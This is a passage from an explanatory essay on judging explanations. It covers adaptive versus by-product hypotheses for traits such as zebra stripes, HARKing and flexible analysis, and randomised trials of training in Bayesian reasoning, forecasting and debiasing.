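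Mayr is right that a failure is a reason to try something else, but each failure should also make a non-adaptive explanation more probable. Suppose a biologist gives a 20 per cent probability to a trait being a by-product and 20 per cent to each of four adaptive hypotheses. If a decisive test rules out one of the four, the probability that the trait is a by-product rises to 25 per cent, then to 33 per cent after a second failure and 50 per cent after a third. A biologist who remains 80 per cent sure that some adaptive story is right, however many have failed, is making the mistake Gould and Lewontin describe.

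By-product explanations are testable too, and testing them doesn't require proving that something happened by chance. Gould and Lewontin suggest that *Tyrannosaurus* had tiny arms because of how its arms grew relative to its larger head and hind legs. Biologists can check this by measuring how the sizes of these parts are related in similar animals.

Adaptive hypotheses also make predictions about other species. Mayr describes how Robert Traub found that unrelated fleas living on the same kind of host had evolved similar bristles, suited to the host's hair. The match was so close that Traub could look at a new species of flea and correctly describe some features of its host. It matters that the fleas were unrelated because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* explains, closely related species may have inherited a trait from one ancestor, in which case they do not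 provide independent evidence.

Another method is to work out what the best design would be and compare it with the real one. Olson and Arroyo-Santos describe, for example, a model of the networks that carry materials through the body. A network needs a large surface to exchange materials but short distances to transport them, and the best compromise is a network that keeps branching into smaller copies of itself, as lungs, kidneys and trees do. Measurements of plants also agree with the model's numerical predictions, which is much stronger evidence than the general resemblance.

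The test that best answers Gould and Lewontin compares an adaptive explanation directly with a non-adaptive one. A biologist can fit one model that includes only natural selection and another that adds random change or limits on how the animal develops, then see which predicts the trait better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many papers still claim a trait is the best possible design without naming any alternative. Even the best tests rely on some assumptions, because nobody can observe how much a trait varied in extinct populations or whether their young inherited it.

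### Why zebras have stripes

People have been proposing explanations for zebra stripes since the 1850s. *Sunlit zebra stripes may confuse the thermal perception of blood vessels* lists many of them, including camouflage, dazzling predators, making the animal look bigger, and helping zebras recognise one another. Two others, that stripes keep zebras cool and that they keep biting flies away, have had unusually direct tests.

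According to the cooling hypothesis, black stripes heat up more than white ones in the sun, and the difference sets up small air currents that help sweat evaporate. *How the zebra got its stripes* (Larison et al., 2015) seemed to support this hypothesis when it found that temperature predicted how strongly striped zebras were in different parts of Africa. But biting flies are also more numerous in the north, where the stripes are boldest, so this pattern is unsurprising whether stripes cool zebras or deter flies.

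Caro, Argueta and colleagues (2019), in *Benefits of zebra stripes*, tested the fly hypothesis on a farm in Somerset that kept three zebras alongside its horses. Horseflies circled zebras and horses at rates that did not differ significantly, but landed 0.26 times a minute on zebras and 1.08 on horses. The zebras might have smelled different or moved more, so the team also put black, white and striped coats on seven horses, for half an hour each in random order. Far fewer flies landed on the striped coat than on the other two, while the horses' bare heads attracted about the same number whichever coat they wore. This makes it hard to attribute the result to a change in the number of flies, though the observers knew what the experiment was testing and the coats were made of different materials.

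The cooling hypothesis did worse. *Zebra stripes* (Ireland and Ruxton, 2025) reviews an experiment in which barrels covered with striped hides stayed no cooler than other barrels. The hides were dry, so the experiment couldn't test whether stripes help sweat evaporate. In another experiment, researchers used imaging that makes moving air visible, and the predicted currents did not form.

The table shows how these results combine. The probabilities are rough guesses, chosen only to show the reasoning.

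| Evidence | Probability if stripes evolved to deter flies | Probability if they evolved for cooling | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes are bolder where it is hotter | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 to 1 for cooling |
| Horseflies seldom land on stripes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 to 1 for flies |
| No cooling currents appear | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 to 1 for flies |

The first 0.2 is the chance that stripes would happen to repel flies even if they evolved for cooling. The second is the chance that the experiments missed real currents. If the two hypotheses start equally probable and the results are independent under each, the fly hypothesis is favored by about 10 to 1. If someone who distrusts both tests raised each 0.2 to 0.5, the fly hypothesis would still be favored, but only by 1.6 to 1.

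The fly hypothesis has survived its tests so far, but it doesn't explain everything about zebra stripes. Ireland and Ruxton note that spots and checks deter horseflies too. Some zebras have weak stripes or none on their bellies and legs, where many flies prefer to bite, and two of the three species live in dry country with fewer flies. Tombak and colleagues (2022) found in Kenya that stable flies avoided the widest and narrowest stripes equally (*Zebras of all stripes repel biting flies at close range*), so flies probably don't explain why stripe width differs between species. *Concordance on zebra stripes* suggests that body stripes may be a spandrel, a genetic by-product of leg stripes.

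Ireland and Ruxton favour another idea, which they had proposed themselves, to explain the features of the stripes that flies do not. Stripes may make zebras easy for other grazing animals to recognise, which would encourage mixed herds that are safer from predators. The idea fits many known features of the stripes, but Ireland and Ruxton acknowledge that nobody has tested it, and so far it has no more support than Barash's explanation of the bluebirds had.

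### Hypotheses written after the results

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named a similar practice in research papers *HARKing*, or hypothesising after the results are known. A researcher looks at the results, thinks of a hypothesis that would explain them, and writes the paper as if the hypothesis had come first. Some respected advice had encouraged this. In 1987 the psychologist Daryl Bem told students to write the article that makes the most sense once they have seen the results, rather than the one they had planned.

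Kerr objected to hiding that a hypothesis came from the data, not to getting ideas from data, which is how many discoveries begin. Readers think the hypothesis passed a test it could have failed, and they never learn about the original hypothesis that did fail. Researchers also attach theories to chance results, and the firefighter experiments showed that people can explain even a link that an experimenter picked at random.

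Chance results are easy to find, because researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data. They usually call a result *statistically significant* if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no real effect. In 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect, in which researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add participants if the first result was not significant, adjust for sex, and leave out one of three conditions. With all these options, they could report a significant result 61 per cent of the time. Simmons and colleagues then used similar freedom in a real experiment, and reported the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students about a year and a half younger.

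This freedom makes a significant result much weaker evidence for a real effect. Suppose a study would detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time. If the researchers planned a single analysis in advance, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16 to 1, in favour of the effect. If they could have reached significance 61 per cent of the time when there was no effect, the ratio can't be higher than 1/0.61, or about 1.6 to 1.

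Researchers don't have to try every analysis for this to happen. They may run just one test, and honestly report that, but choose it because of a pattern they noticed in the data. If the data had come out differently, they would have chosen another. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

### Plausible hypotheses that are mostly false

A defender might answer that the hypothesis made sense anyway. Gelman responds to this argument in his post about the four dice rolls. He discusses a famous claim that students walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age, a result that another team failed to repeat. A defender of the research replied that the field had moved on, because a later study had found that people who like the elderly slow down, while those who dislike them speed up. As with the eastern bluebirds, an extra assumption allowed two conflicting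 results to count as support for the same theory.

Gelman points out that the opposite effect would have been just as easy to explain, since reading about old age might remind students that they are young. The effect might also depend on a person's sex, income, politics or marital status, or on whether they have an older brother or their grandparents are alive. He thinks it would be easy to list 1,296 such possibilities, the number of different results from four rolls of a die. Unlike the dice results, several of these effects could be real at once, but they can't all be large, because people's behaviour would then vary far more than it does.

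Each hypothesis can therefore be plausible by itself and still be improbable. If one in a hundred is true, the prior odds against any particular one are 99 to 1. A significant result from a single planned analysis, with a likelihood ratio of 16 to 1, raises its probability from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. A result from the flexible analysis raises it to 1.6 per cent at most. Gelman's solution is to estimate all the possible effects together in one statistical model, which assumes most of them are small and so reduces estimates that look large only by chance.

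### How common the practice is

Surveys give a better idea of frequency than case histories do. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published a survey of about 2,000 American psychologists. Of those who answered without a special incentive to be honest, 27 per cent admitted having reported an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 35 per cent of those who had such an incentive. Hannah Fraser and colleagues asked 807 ecologists and evolutionary biologists a similar question in 2018, and 51 per cent said they had done this at least once.

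In these figures, someone who invented a prediction once in a long career counts the same as someone who does it in every paper, so they don't mean that a third or half of all papers contain invented predictions. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz made this point in 2016 and found much lower rates when they asked psychologists how often they did such things. But some people may not admit to the practice, or may not realise they have done it, because hindsight bias can make a surprising result seem expected.

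In *preregistration*, researchers deposit their hypothesis and planned analysis in a public archive before they collect the data, so readers can see which came first. In a *Registered Report*, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared the two kinds of psychology paper in 2021. They found that 96 per cent of 152 ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of 71 Registered Reports. Many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because their authors doubted the original findings, but among the 30 that did not, the figure was still only 50 per cent.

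Part of this gap comes from ordinary studies that failed and nobody published, and part may come from HARKing and flexible analysis. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas. The comparison can't separate these causes, but good theories alone are unlikely to explain a rate of 96 per cent, because even a correct hypothesis often fails to produce a significant result when a study is small.

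In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin made a similar comparison among large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published later did, after researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may not account for the whole drop.

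### When it matters which came first

Under Bayes' rule, a theory's likelihood doesn't depend on when someone thought of it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra movement for decades, but it still counted fully as evidence for Einstein's theory of general relativity, which he could not have adjusted to match it. Philosophers call explaining known facts *accommodation*, as opposed to *prediction*.

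We can still learn something about how a person arrived at a theory from whether it came before or after the evidence. The philosopher Patrick Maher gave an example in 1988. One person correctly predicts 99 tosses of a coin and says that the next will be heads. Another writes down the same 99 tosses after seeing them and makes the same prediction. Both now propose the same sequence of 100 tosses, so their theories fit the evidence equally well. But the first person almost certainly knows something about the coin, while the second could have written down whatever sequence came up. If the second person opened the coin and showed us a mechanism that produces exactly this sequence, it would no longer matter that the first had predicted the tosses in advance.

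So timing matters when we can't see how many other theories or analyses a researcher could have chosen. It matters much less if the paper reports all of them, or if the likelihoods come from a source the researcher couldn't adjust, such as other restaurants' accounts in the roadworks example.

New evidence can also fix the problem, as the history of the fly hypothesis shows. Researchers first suspected that zebra stripes kept away tsetse flies. But when Tim Caro walked around in patterned suits in Tanzania, horizontal stripes attracted more tsetse flies than plain suits did, except for black ones. He then suggested that stripes might work better against horseflies. On its own, that suggestion replaced one adaptive story with another, which is what Gould and Lewontin had complained about. The later Somerset experiments put it to the test, because the horseflies could have landed on the striped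 coats as often as on the others.

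## Trials of teaching Bayesian and statistical reasoning

The restaurant owner has no journal to enforce preregistration, but teaching might still improve his or her reasoning. Psychologists have tested lessons lasting from half an hour to a semester. Most improve people's answers to the kind of problem they practised. It is less clear whether they help people rank their own theories, because in most trials the researchers supplied both the theories and the likelihoods.

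### One test result, worked two ways

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, use an example about breast cancer screening. One per cent of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 90 per cent of women with cancer and for 9 per cent of women without it. How probable is it that a woman with a positive result has cancer? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

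P(cancer|positive) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

The same problem is easier with counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 test positive. That makes about 98 positive results, of which 9, or about 9 per cent, come from women with cancer.

Psychologists call counts of this kind *natural frequencies*, and the 300 restaurants with falling takings were an example. Natural frequencies help because they already include the prior probability. Only 9 women with cancer test positive, because only 10 have cancer to begin with. Turning the percentages into "90 out of 100" and "9 out of 100" would lose this advantage, because the two groups would then look equally large.

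A common mistake is to answer 90 per cent, which is the likelihood and not the posterior probability.

A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of earlier studies on how much natural frequencies help people who have had no training. On average, about 5 per cent of people solved problems like this one when the figures were probabilities, and about 25 per cent did when they were natural frequencies, according to *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025).

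The benefit of natural frequencies also varies. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), from an earlier stage of the same project, found a smaller benefit when both versions of a problem came with a picture. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. According to the review *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (2015), researchers largely agree on how to write problems that people find easier, but still argue about why natural frequencies and pictures help.

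### Teaching the formula or the counts

Doctors and judges usually receive probabilities, so they would have to convert them into counts themselves. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a computer tutorial that taught people to do this, and compared it with one that taught them to put the probabilities into Bayes' formula. People who learned to use counts improved more at first and retained more of what they had learned. The two groups did equally well at applying their method to new kinds of problem.

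In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio taught 113 students either Bayes's theorem or one of three ways of laying out counts. All four groups did equally well immediately after the lesson, but four weeks later the students who had learned the theorem solved fewer problems than the others. One possible reason is that students who forget part of the theorem are stuck, while those taught with counts can work out the rest if they remember to imagine 1,000 people.

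Steib and colleagues, in a trial led from the University of Regensburg, compared four computer courses with no course at all. They assigned 515 law and medical students to the five groups at random. The courses took 32 minutes on average, and each taught a different method:

- The *double tree* divides an imaginary group of, say, 10,000 people by whether they have the disease and then by test result. It then brings together everyone with the same result, so that all the positive tests appear in one place.
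- The *unit square* shows the same groups as areas of a square, drawn in proportion to their size.
- The third course taught natural frequencies without a picture.
- The fourth taught the tree diagram that German schools use, which shows probabilities and no counts.

Before the courses, students solved about 15 per cent of the problems. The table gives the estimated scores afterwards for a student with an average school grade in mathematics.

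| Course | Correct straight after | Correct about eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Double tree | 72% | 57% |
| School tree diagram | 58% | 38% |
| Natural frequencies, no picture | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 26% | 25% |

The students who took no course also improved, by about 10 points, probably because they had practised on the earlier test and two of its questions came up again. Comparing each course with this group is therefore fairer than comparing it with the students' own starting scores. Compared with no course, the double tree added 46 points straight after the lesson and 32 points eight weeks later. Natural frequencies without a picture added 30 points at first but only 9 later.

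Counts alone did no better than the school diagram, which doesn't fit Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's results well. Steib and colleagues suggest that the school course did well because it had a picture, or because experienced teachers had helped design it. A picture may matter as much as the counts. In *Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems*, Sirock, Vogel and Seufert (2026) also found that students learned more from a unit square or a two-by-two table than from the formula.

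The students' notes help to explain the scores. Eight weeks after the course, half of the students who had learned the double tree still drew it, compared with 22 per cent for the unit square. But 78 per cent of the school-diagram group still drew their tree and their scores had fallen anyway, so remembering a diagram isn't enough if it doesn't make the answer easy to see.

Teachers can also combine instruction with better wording. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 medical students a one-hour lesson on natural frequencies and tested them before and after. The share of correct answers rose from 34 to 64 per cent when the question used probabilities, and from 68 to 89 per cent when it used natural frequencies. Rewording the question therefore helped about as much as the hour's teaching. The trial had no untrained group, and the students answered the same questions twice within a short time, so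 some of the improvement after the lesson may be due to practice.

### Problems that supply the likelihoods

In all of these courses, the problems named the hypothesis and stated every probability needed, so the students only had to combine the numbers. An owner who had learned the double tree could draw one for 300 restaurants and find that roadworks are three times as probable as a competitor, but only if someone supplied the 2 to 1 odds and the likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.6. The trials did not test whether students could think of roadworks as an explanation or estimate the 0.6 themselves, which is the central difficulty in ranking theories.

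Medical tests are also an unusually easy case because researchers can measure how often a positive result has some cause other than cancer. "The woman does not have cancer" works like the catch-all hypothesis, since it covers all those other causes, and researchers can find the likelihood, 9 per cent, by testing many women without cancer and counting the positive results. Nobody has collected a sample of restaurants whose takings fell for unknown reasons and counted how many lost only lunch trade.

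All the courses made students less likely to make the typical errors, including giving the likelihood as the answer. This error fell more in the three courses with a picture than in the one that taught natural frequencies without a picture, where it fell about as much as in the group that took no course. Avoiding the error also matters outside medicine, because it helps protect people against theories that fit the evidence well but were very improbable to begin with. To benefit, they must notice that a question has the same structure as the mammogram problem, which the wording of the test questions made obvious.

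### Five rules over a semester

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied a course that concentrated on noticing when a rule applies. It taught five rules, none of which needs a calculation:

- Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.
- Ignore money and effort that you can't recover.
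- Compare an option with the best alternative.
- Don't expect independent events, such as coin tosses, to even out.

The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. For example, someone eats a chocolate bar, has acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Most students saw the problem, and the teacher asked them to commit to the rule. They also learned a rhyme for it, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses." For the rest of the semester they met harder cases, with the five rules mixed together, so they had to work out which one applied. When a student missed one, the teacher reminded them of the easy case they had agreed on.

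Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in two of these classes with 284 students in three other introductory philosophy classes. The students read short sets of facts and rated how much reason each set gave to accept a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). On four of the rules, the trained students improved much more than the others, with effects between 0.91 and 2.01 standard deviations. Neither group improved much on the rule about independent events, perhaps because most students got that question right at the start.

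### Correlation and regression to the mean

Two of the rules apply directly to invented causes. In the question about correlation, Moldova passes a law to reduce crime, and crime falls by 3 per cent over the next two years. The stated conclusion is that the law worked. Crime may have been falling anyway, however easy that story is to believe. If crime falls by this much in half of all two-year periods without a new law, the likelihood ratio in favour of the law can't be higher than 2 to 1.

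The other rule concerns *regression to the mean*. An extreme result is usually due partly to luck, and equally extreme luck seldom comes twice in a row, so the next result tends to be closer to the average. Suppose you roll two dice and get a total of 3, then blow on the dice and roll again. The new total has a 33 in 36 chance of being higher, even if blowing does nothing. If the theory were that blowing guarantees a higher total, getting one would favour that theory by a likelihood ratio of only 36 to 33, or about 1.1 to 1.

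Bishop and colleagues asked about Sam, a baseball player who does extra mental exercises after every bad game and almost always plays better in the next one. A good player would usually do better after a bad game anyway. People who don't know about regression to the mean can easily invent a reason why the exercises work, and they will see more evidence for it each time Sam's play improves after a bad game.

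| Question | Group | Start of semester | End of semester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova's law (correlation) | Trained | 4.34 | 2.73 |
| | Untrained | 4.54 | 4.65 |
| Sam's exercises (regression) | Trained | 4.52 | 2.04 |
| | Untrained | 4.74 | 4.96 |

These scores could also fall if the course taught students to doubt everything. To check this, Bishop and colleagues added a second version of the Moldova question, which said that crime had fallen by only 1 per cent in similar countries without such a law. This comparison shows roughly what would have happened in Moldova without the law, so it gives at least moderate reason to believe that the law worked. At the end of the semester, the trained students rated this version 3.97, well above the 2.73 they gave the version without a comparison. The untrained students rated it 4.24, slightly below the 4.65 they gave the version without a comparison.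 The trained students had learned to look for a comparison, which the untrained students don't seem to have noticed was important.

Sixteen months later, 94 of the students, including 28 from the trained classes, answered new questions. In the new regression question, a swimming coach gives an award after a great race, and the winners usually swim more slowly in their next race. Bishop and colleagues report effects of 0.83 to 1.06 for the four rules, but these figures combine all three tests, including the one at the end of the semester. Based on the means for the last test alone, the gap between the groups was about 1.0 standard deviation for correlation and 0.6 for regression. That is a large effect for a course that ended more than a year earlier, but it is uncertain because there were only 28 trained students.

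By then, scepticism may have accounted for some of the gap. The trained students rated a new question with a good comparison at 3.68, compared with 4.17 for the untrained students. The 0.5-point difference could be due to chance. If it was real, and general scepticism lowered every rating equally, scepticism would explain about a third of the 1.6-point gap on the correlation question and nearly half of the 1.1-point gap on the regression question.

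The researchers did not assign students to classes at random. Students who chose a course on critical thinking may have been more eager to learn the rules, although the two groups started with similar scores. One of the three researchers also taught the trained classes, the tests used the same format as the lessons, and each test had only one question per rule. So the results show that students can learn and remember these rules, but the effects might be smaller with another teacher or a different kind of test.

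This test came closer to the real difficulty than the mammogram problem did. The students received a hypothesis but no probabilities, and the question didn't mention a rival hypothesis. They had to realise that they would expect the same facts even if the hypothesis was false, which amounts to roughly estimating a likelihood. They did not have to say what else might have reduced crime, or how probable that was. Bishop and colleagues also didn't test whether trained students stop inventing their own causes, which the students in the firefighter experiments did readily.

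### Training forecasters on real events

Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence services sponsored tournaments in which volunteers forecast real political and economic events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Forecasters gave a probability and could change it until the question closed. During the first two years, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues tested training that took about 45 minutes (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014).

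They randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of training or to none. *Probability training* taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates when available, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. *Scenario training* taught them to imagine more possible futures and make sure the probabilities of all the outcomes added up to 100 per cent.

Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a probability of 90 per cent scores 0.02 if it happens (0.1² + 0.1²) and 1.62 if it doesn't (0.9² + 0.9²). Answering 50 per cent to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 whatever happens.

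| Forecasters working alone, first year | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In the first year, both kinds of training improved accuracy across all the forecasters, and probability training helped more. The improvement was modest. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave the true outcome a probability of 55 per cent would score about 0.40, and one who gave it 58 per cent would score about 0.36. Probability training helped again in the second year, even though some people in the untrained group had taken scenario training the year before.

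Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the tournaments for all four years. Training that took less than an hour improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with no training. The researchers think longer training could do more, but they don't know which parts of the training they tested were helpful.

One part was to find a *reference class*, a group of similar cases that can supply a prior probability. Chang and colleagues apply the idea to the American claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 26 of the world's 194 countries (13 per cent) had such weapons, as did 3 of the 18 countries in the Middle East (17 per cent). Analysts who were nearly certain about Iraq should at least have asked what evidence justified a probability so far above these figures. But the prior depends heavily on the choice of class. Iraq had used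 chemical weapons in the 1980s, and countries with that history are more likely than most to have them later, so a class limited to those countries would probably have given a higher prior.

These trials are the best test on real questions. The researchers assigned people at random, and the forecasters had to find their own evidence and judge the likelihoods themselves. They made their forecasts before the outcomes happened, so they couldn't fit them to the results. But every question listed the possible outcomes, so the forecasters didn't have to come up with the hypotheses. They could also improve just by choosing better priors, without getting better at judging how strongly news favoured one outcome over another. Scenario training, which came closest to teaching people to think of new possibilities, helped less than probability training.

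The forecasters were not typical of the public. All had a degree, and they had volunteered for a demanding task that began with about two hours of tests. Forecasts are also easier to check than explanations. Everyone eventually learned whether Berlusconi had left office, but the restaurant owner may never find out why lunch trade fell.

### How these results compare with other trials

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of debiasing training for students, with 10,941 participants. In the 41 trials whose results they could combine, training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained student would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about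 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if training had no effect.

Even this small average may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in its design or reporting could have distorted the result. They also found some risk that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The average covers many biases and methods, so it doesn't predict the effect of any one course. Some errors seemed especially hard to correct, including judging probability by resemblance, as people do when they think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

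Bishop and colleagues found effects three to eight times as large as this average. A semester of practice could well achieve more than a short lesson, but the lack of random assignment and the close match between lessons and tests may also have raised their figures. Earlier attempts to teach the same two rules had smaller effects. Bishop and colleagues cite a lesson on drawing diagrams of causes that improved students' judgements about correlation by 0.05 standard deviations immediately and 0.33 a week later. They also cite a statistics course after which students were more likely to mention regression to the mean when explaining sports results, with an effect of 0.42 to 0.48. They think most successful training has an effect of about 0.5, with exceptions such as a set of videos about biases.

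Students can do well on such measures even if they never use what they learned to judge a theory of their own. Swaryandini and colleagues conclude that training reduces bias on the tasks it targets, but that researchers still don't know whether it improves decisions outside the classroom.

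## Trials of considering alternatives and of bias-awareness training

Courses in statistics and critical thinking teach general rules, which people have to remember to use. A more direct remedy is to ask someone who has explained one claim to explain a different one too. Other programmes teach about biases and let people practise avoiding them. Both approaches lower scores on tests of bias, but few trials have checked whether people then reach more accurate conclusions.

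### Explaining a second outcome

In several experiments in the 1980s, people who had explained one claim became less attached to it after explaining the opposite. It was unclear why. They might have averaged the two stories, or become confused and chosen the middle of the scale. In 1995, Hirt and Markman tested these possibilities with questions that had more than two answers.

Their first experiment was a new version of the firefighter experiments, with 307 students. This time both firefighters had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the cases showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students explained why risk-taking might help, hurt or make no difference, each starting with one of these possibilities, and some then explained another. Finally, all the students rated the link from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no link.

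Students who had explained only why risk-taking helps gave an average rating of 10.1, and those who had explained only why it hurts averaged 5.9. Students who had explained nothing averaged 8.2. The groups that had explained two possibilities each averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, and none differed significantly from the students who had explained nothing.

The second explanation didn't have to be the opposite of the first. The students who explained "helps" and "no difference" ended up close to 8.4, as did those who explained "hurts" and "no difference". If they had averaged their two stories, the first group would have ended up at about 9.1 and the second at about 7.0. Both groups were also as confident as the other students, so they don't seem to have been confused. Hirt and Markman concluded that a second explanation makes an outcome seem less predictable, which leads people to consider further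 possibilities on their own.

The second experiment, with 548 students, was about a football match between two schools. Explaining a convincing win by one team made students favour that team. The effect disappeared when students also explained a close win by the same team, even though the facts they remembered still favoured that team.

In their third experiment, run during the 1993 baseball season, Hirt and Markman asked 115 fans to estimate the probability that the Montreal Expos would finish first in their seven-team division.

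| Whose first-place finish people explained | Average probability for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 46% |
| The Expos' | 69% |
| The Expos', then the St Louis Cardinals' | 45% |
| The Expos', then the Chicago Cubs' | 51% |
| The Expos', then that of another team they chose | 45% |
| The Expos', then the Florida Marlins' | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that hardly anyone expected to win, and explaining how they could win made little difference. People whose second team was plausible also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, although most had not explained a Phillies win. They placed the Phillies second on average, compared with third among people who had explained a win by the Expos alone or by both the Expos and the Marlins. The Phillies were leading at the time and went on to win the division.

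A plausible second explanation brought people's estimates back to about the level given by those who had explained nothing, but that level may have been wrong too. People who had explained nothing ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos. If they also thought the Phillies at least as likely to win, their estimates for the two teams would have added up to at least 92 per cent, leaving at most 8 per cent for the other five teams, four of which they considered reasonable contenders. The second explanation may therefore have undone the effect of the first without correcting people's neglect of the other teams.

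### When a second explanation doesn't help

The less plausible people found the second team, the higher they rated the Expos' chances. This is a problem for anyone with a favourite theory, because its rivals may all seem implausible. Suppose the restaurant owner is sure that the competitor is to blame, and the alternative he or she considers is sabotage by a former waiter. The owner can't easily explain why sabotage would affect only lunch, and so may remain just as sure about the competitor. Considering the roadworks would be more useful, but the owner has to think of them and take them seriously.

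Someone with two good explanations may also feel that they already know enough. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, looked for this effect in two experiments. Students read about a burger-chain manager who complains that her employees are lazy and steal food. They wrote one or two explanations of the problem, then listed the questions they would like to ask. In the first experiment, 204 psychology students read a short description. In the second, 219 business students read a longer one, together with the company's meal policy, its accounts and a plan of a restaurant.

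In the second experiment, a statistical model separated two opposing effects. A detailed second explanation led students to ask about a wider range of topics, but apart from this, having to write two explanations reduced both the number and the range of their questions. The effects roughly cancelled out, so the amount of information students wanted didn't change significantly overall. Writing two explanations may have made students feel they knew enough, but in both experiments, students who had done so were less willing to act without learning more.

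The wording of the task may also matter. In the first experiment, students who had to develop two good explanations together wanted less information than those who had to imagine that their first explanation was wrong. The second experiment found no significant difference of this kind.

### Correcting a belief after a retraction

Hirt and Markman's participants knew they were explaining hypothetical outcomes. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, studied people who had just read a false report. They gave 366 people, most of them in Britain, a summary of a study that supposedly showed that risk-taking firefighters are more successful, then admitted they had made it up. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no link, average belief in the link rose from 4.26 to 5.55 after the report and fell only to 5.10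 after the retraction.

Siebert and Siebert then randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

- The *counter-explanation* group saw one argument for the opposite claim and had to write at least three of their own.
- The *counter-speech* group read three arguments for the opposite claim and tried to think of more.
- The *awareness* group read a short text about how beliefs can outlast the evidence for them, with an example.
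- The control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire.

The results are for the 251 people whose belief was still above its starting level after the retraction.

| Group | At the start | After the retraction | At the end | Effect compared with control, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-explanation | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 0.43 |
| Counter-speech | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 | 1.36 |
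| Awareness | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 | 0.44 |
| Control | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 | – |

Writing arguments and reading about the bias each removed about two-fifths of the belief that had survived the retraction. Reading other people's arguments removed all of it. Siebert and Siebert suggest that some people may not have made the effort to write good arguments, or may have found them hard to think of.

Counter-speech gives people arguments for one side, so it could also turn them against a true claim, and this result doesn't make it the best way to judge theories. Siebert and Siebert counted a treatment as successful if it returned people to their original opinion, and the experiment didn't establish whether risk-taking firefighters really are more successful. The awareness text didn't mention firefighting, so its effect is better evidence that people corrected their own thinking. But it also included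 an instruction not to let the invented study influence their opinion, which some may simply have followed. All the groups gave their final answers immediately afterwards, on a subject that mattered little to most of them.

### Games and videos about bias

*Confirmation bias* is seeking or weighing evidence in a way that favours the theory one already holds. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested whether playing one computer game or watching one video could reduce this and other biases. In one game, *Missing*, players search for a neighbour who has disappeared and face choices that tempt them into biased reasoning. After each of the three episodes, experts explain the biases, and players see how biased their choices were and do practice problems.

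In one type of problem, a cook uses margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the cake turns out well. Players have to test whether the honey was responsible. The game teaches them to bake another cake with the margarine and brown flour but without the honey. This cake will probably be worse if the honey made the difference, and just as good if it didn't. Repeating the original recipe would probably produce a good cake under either theory, so a good result would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

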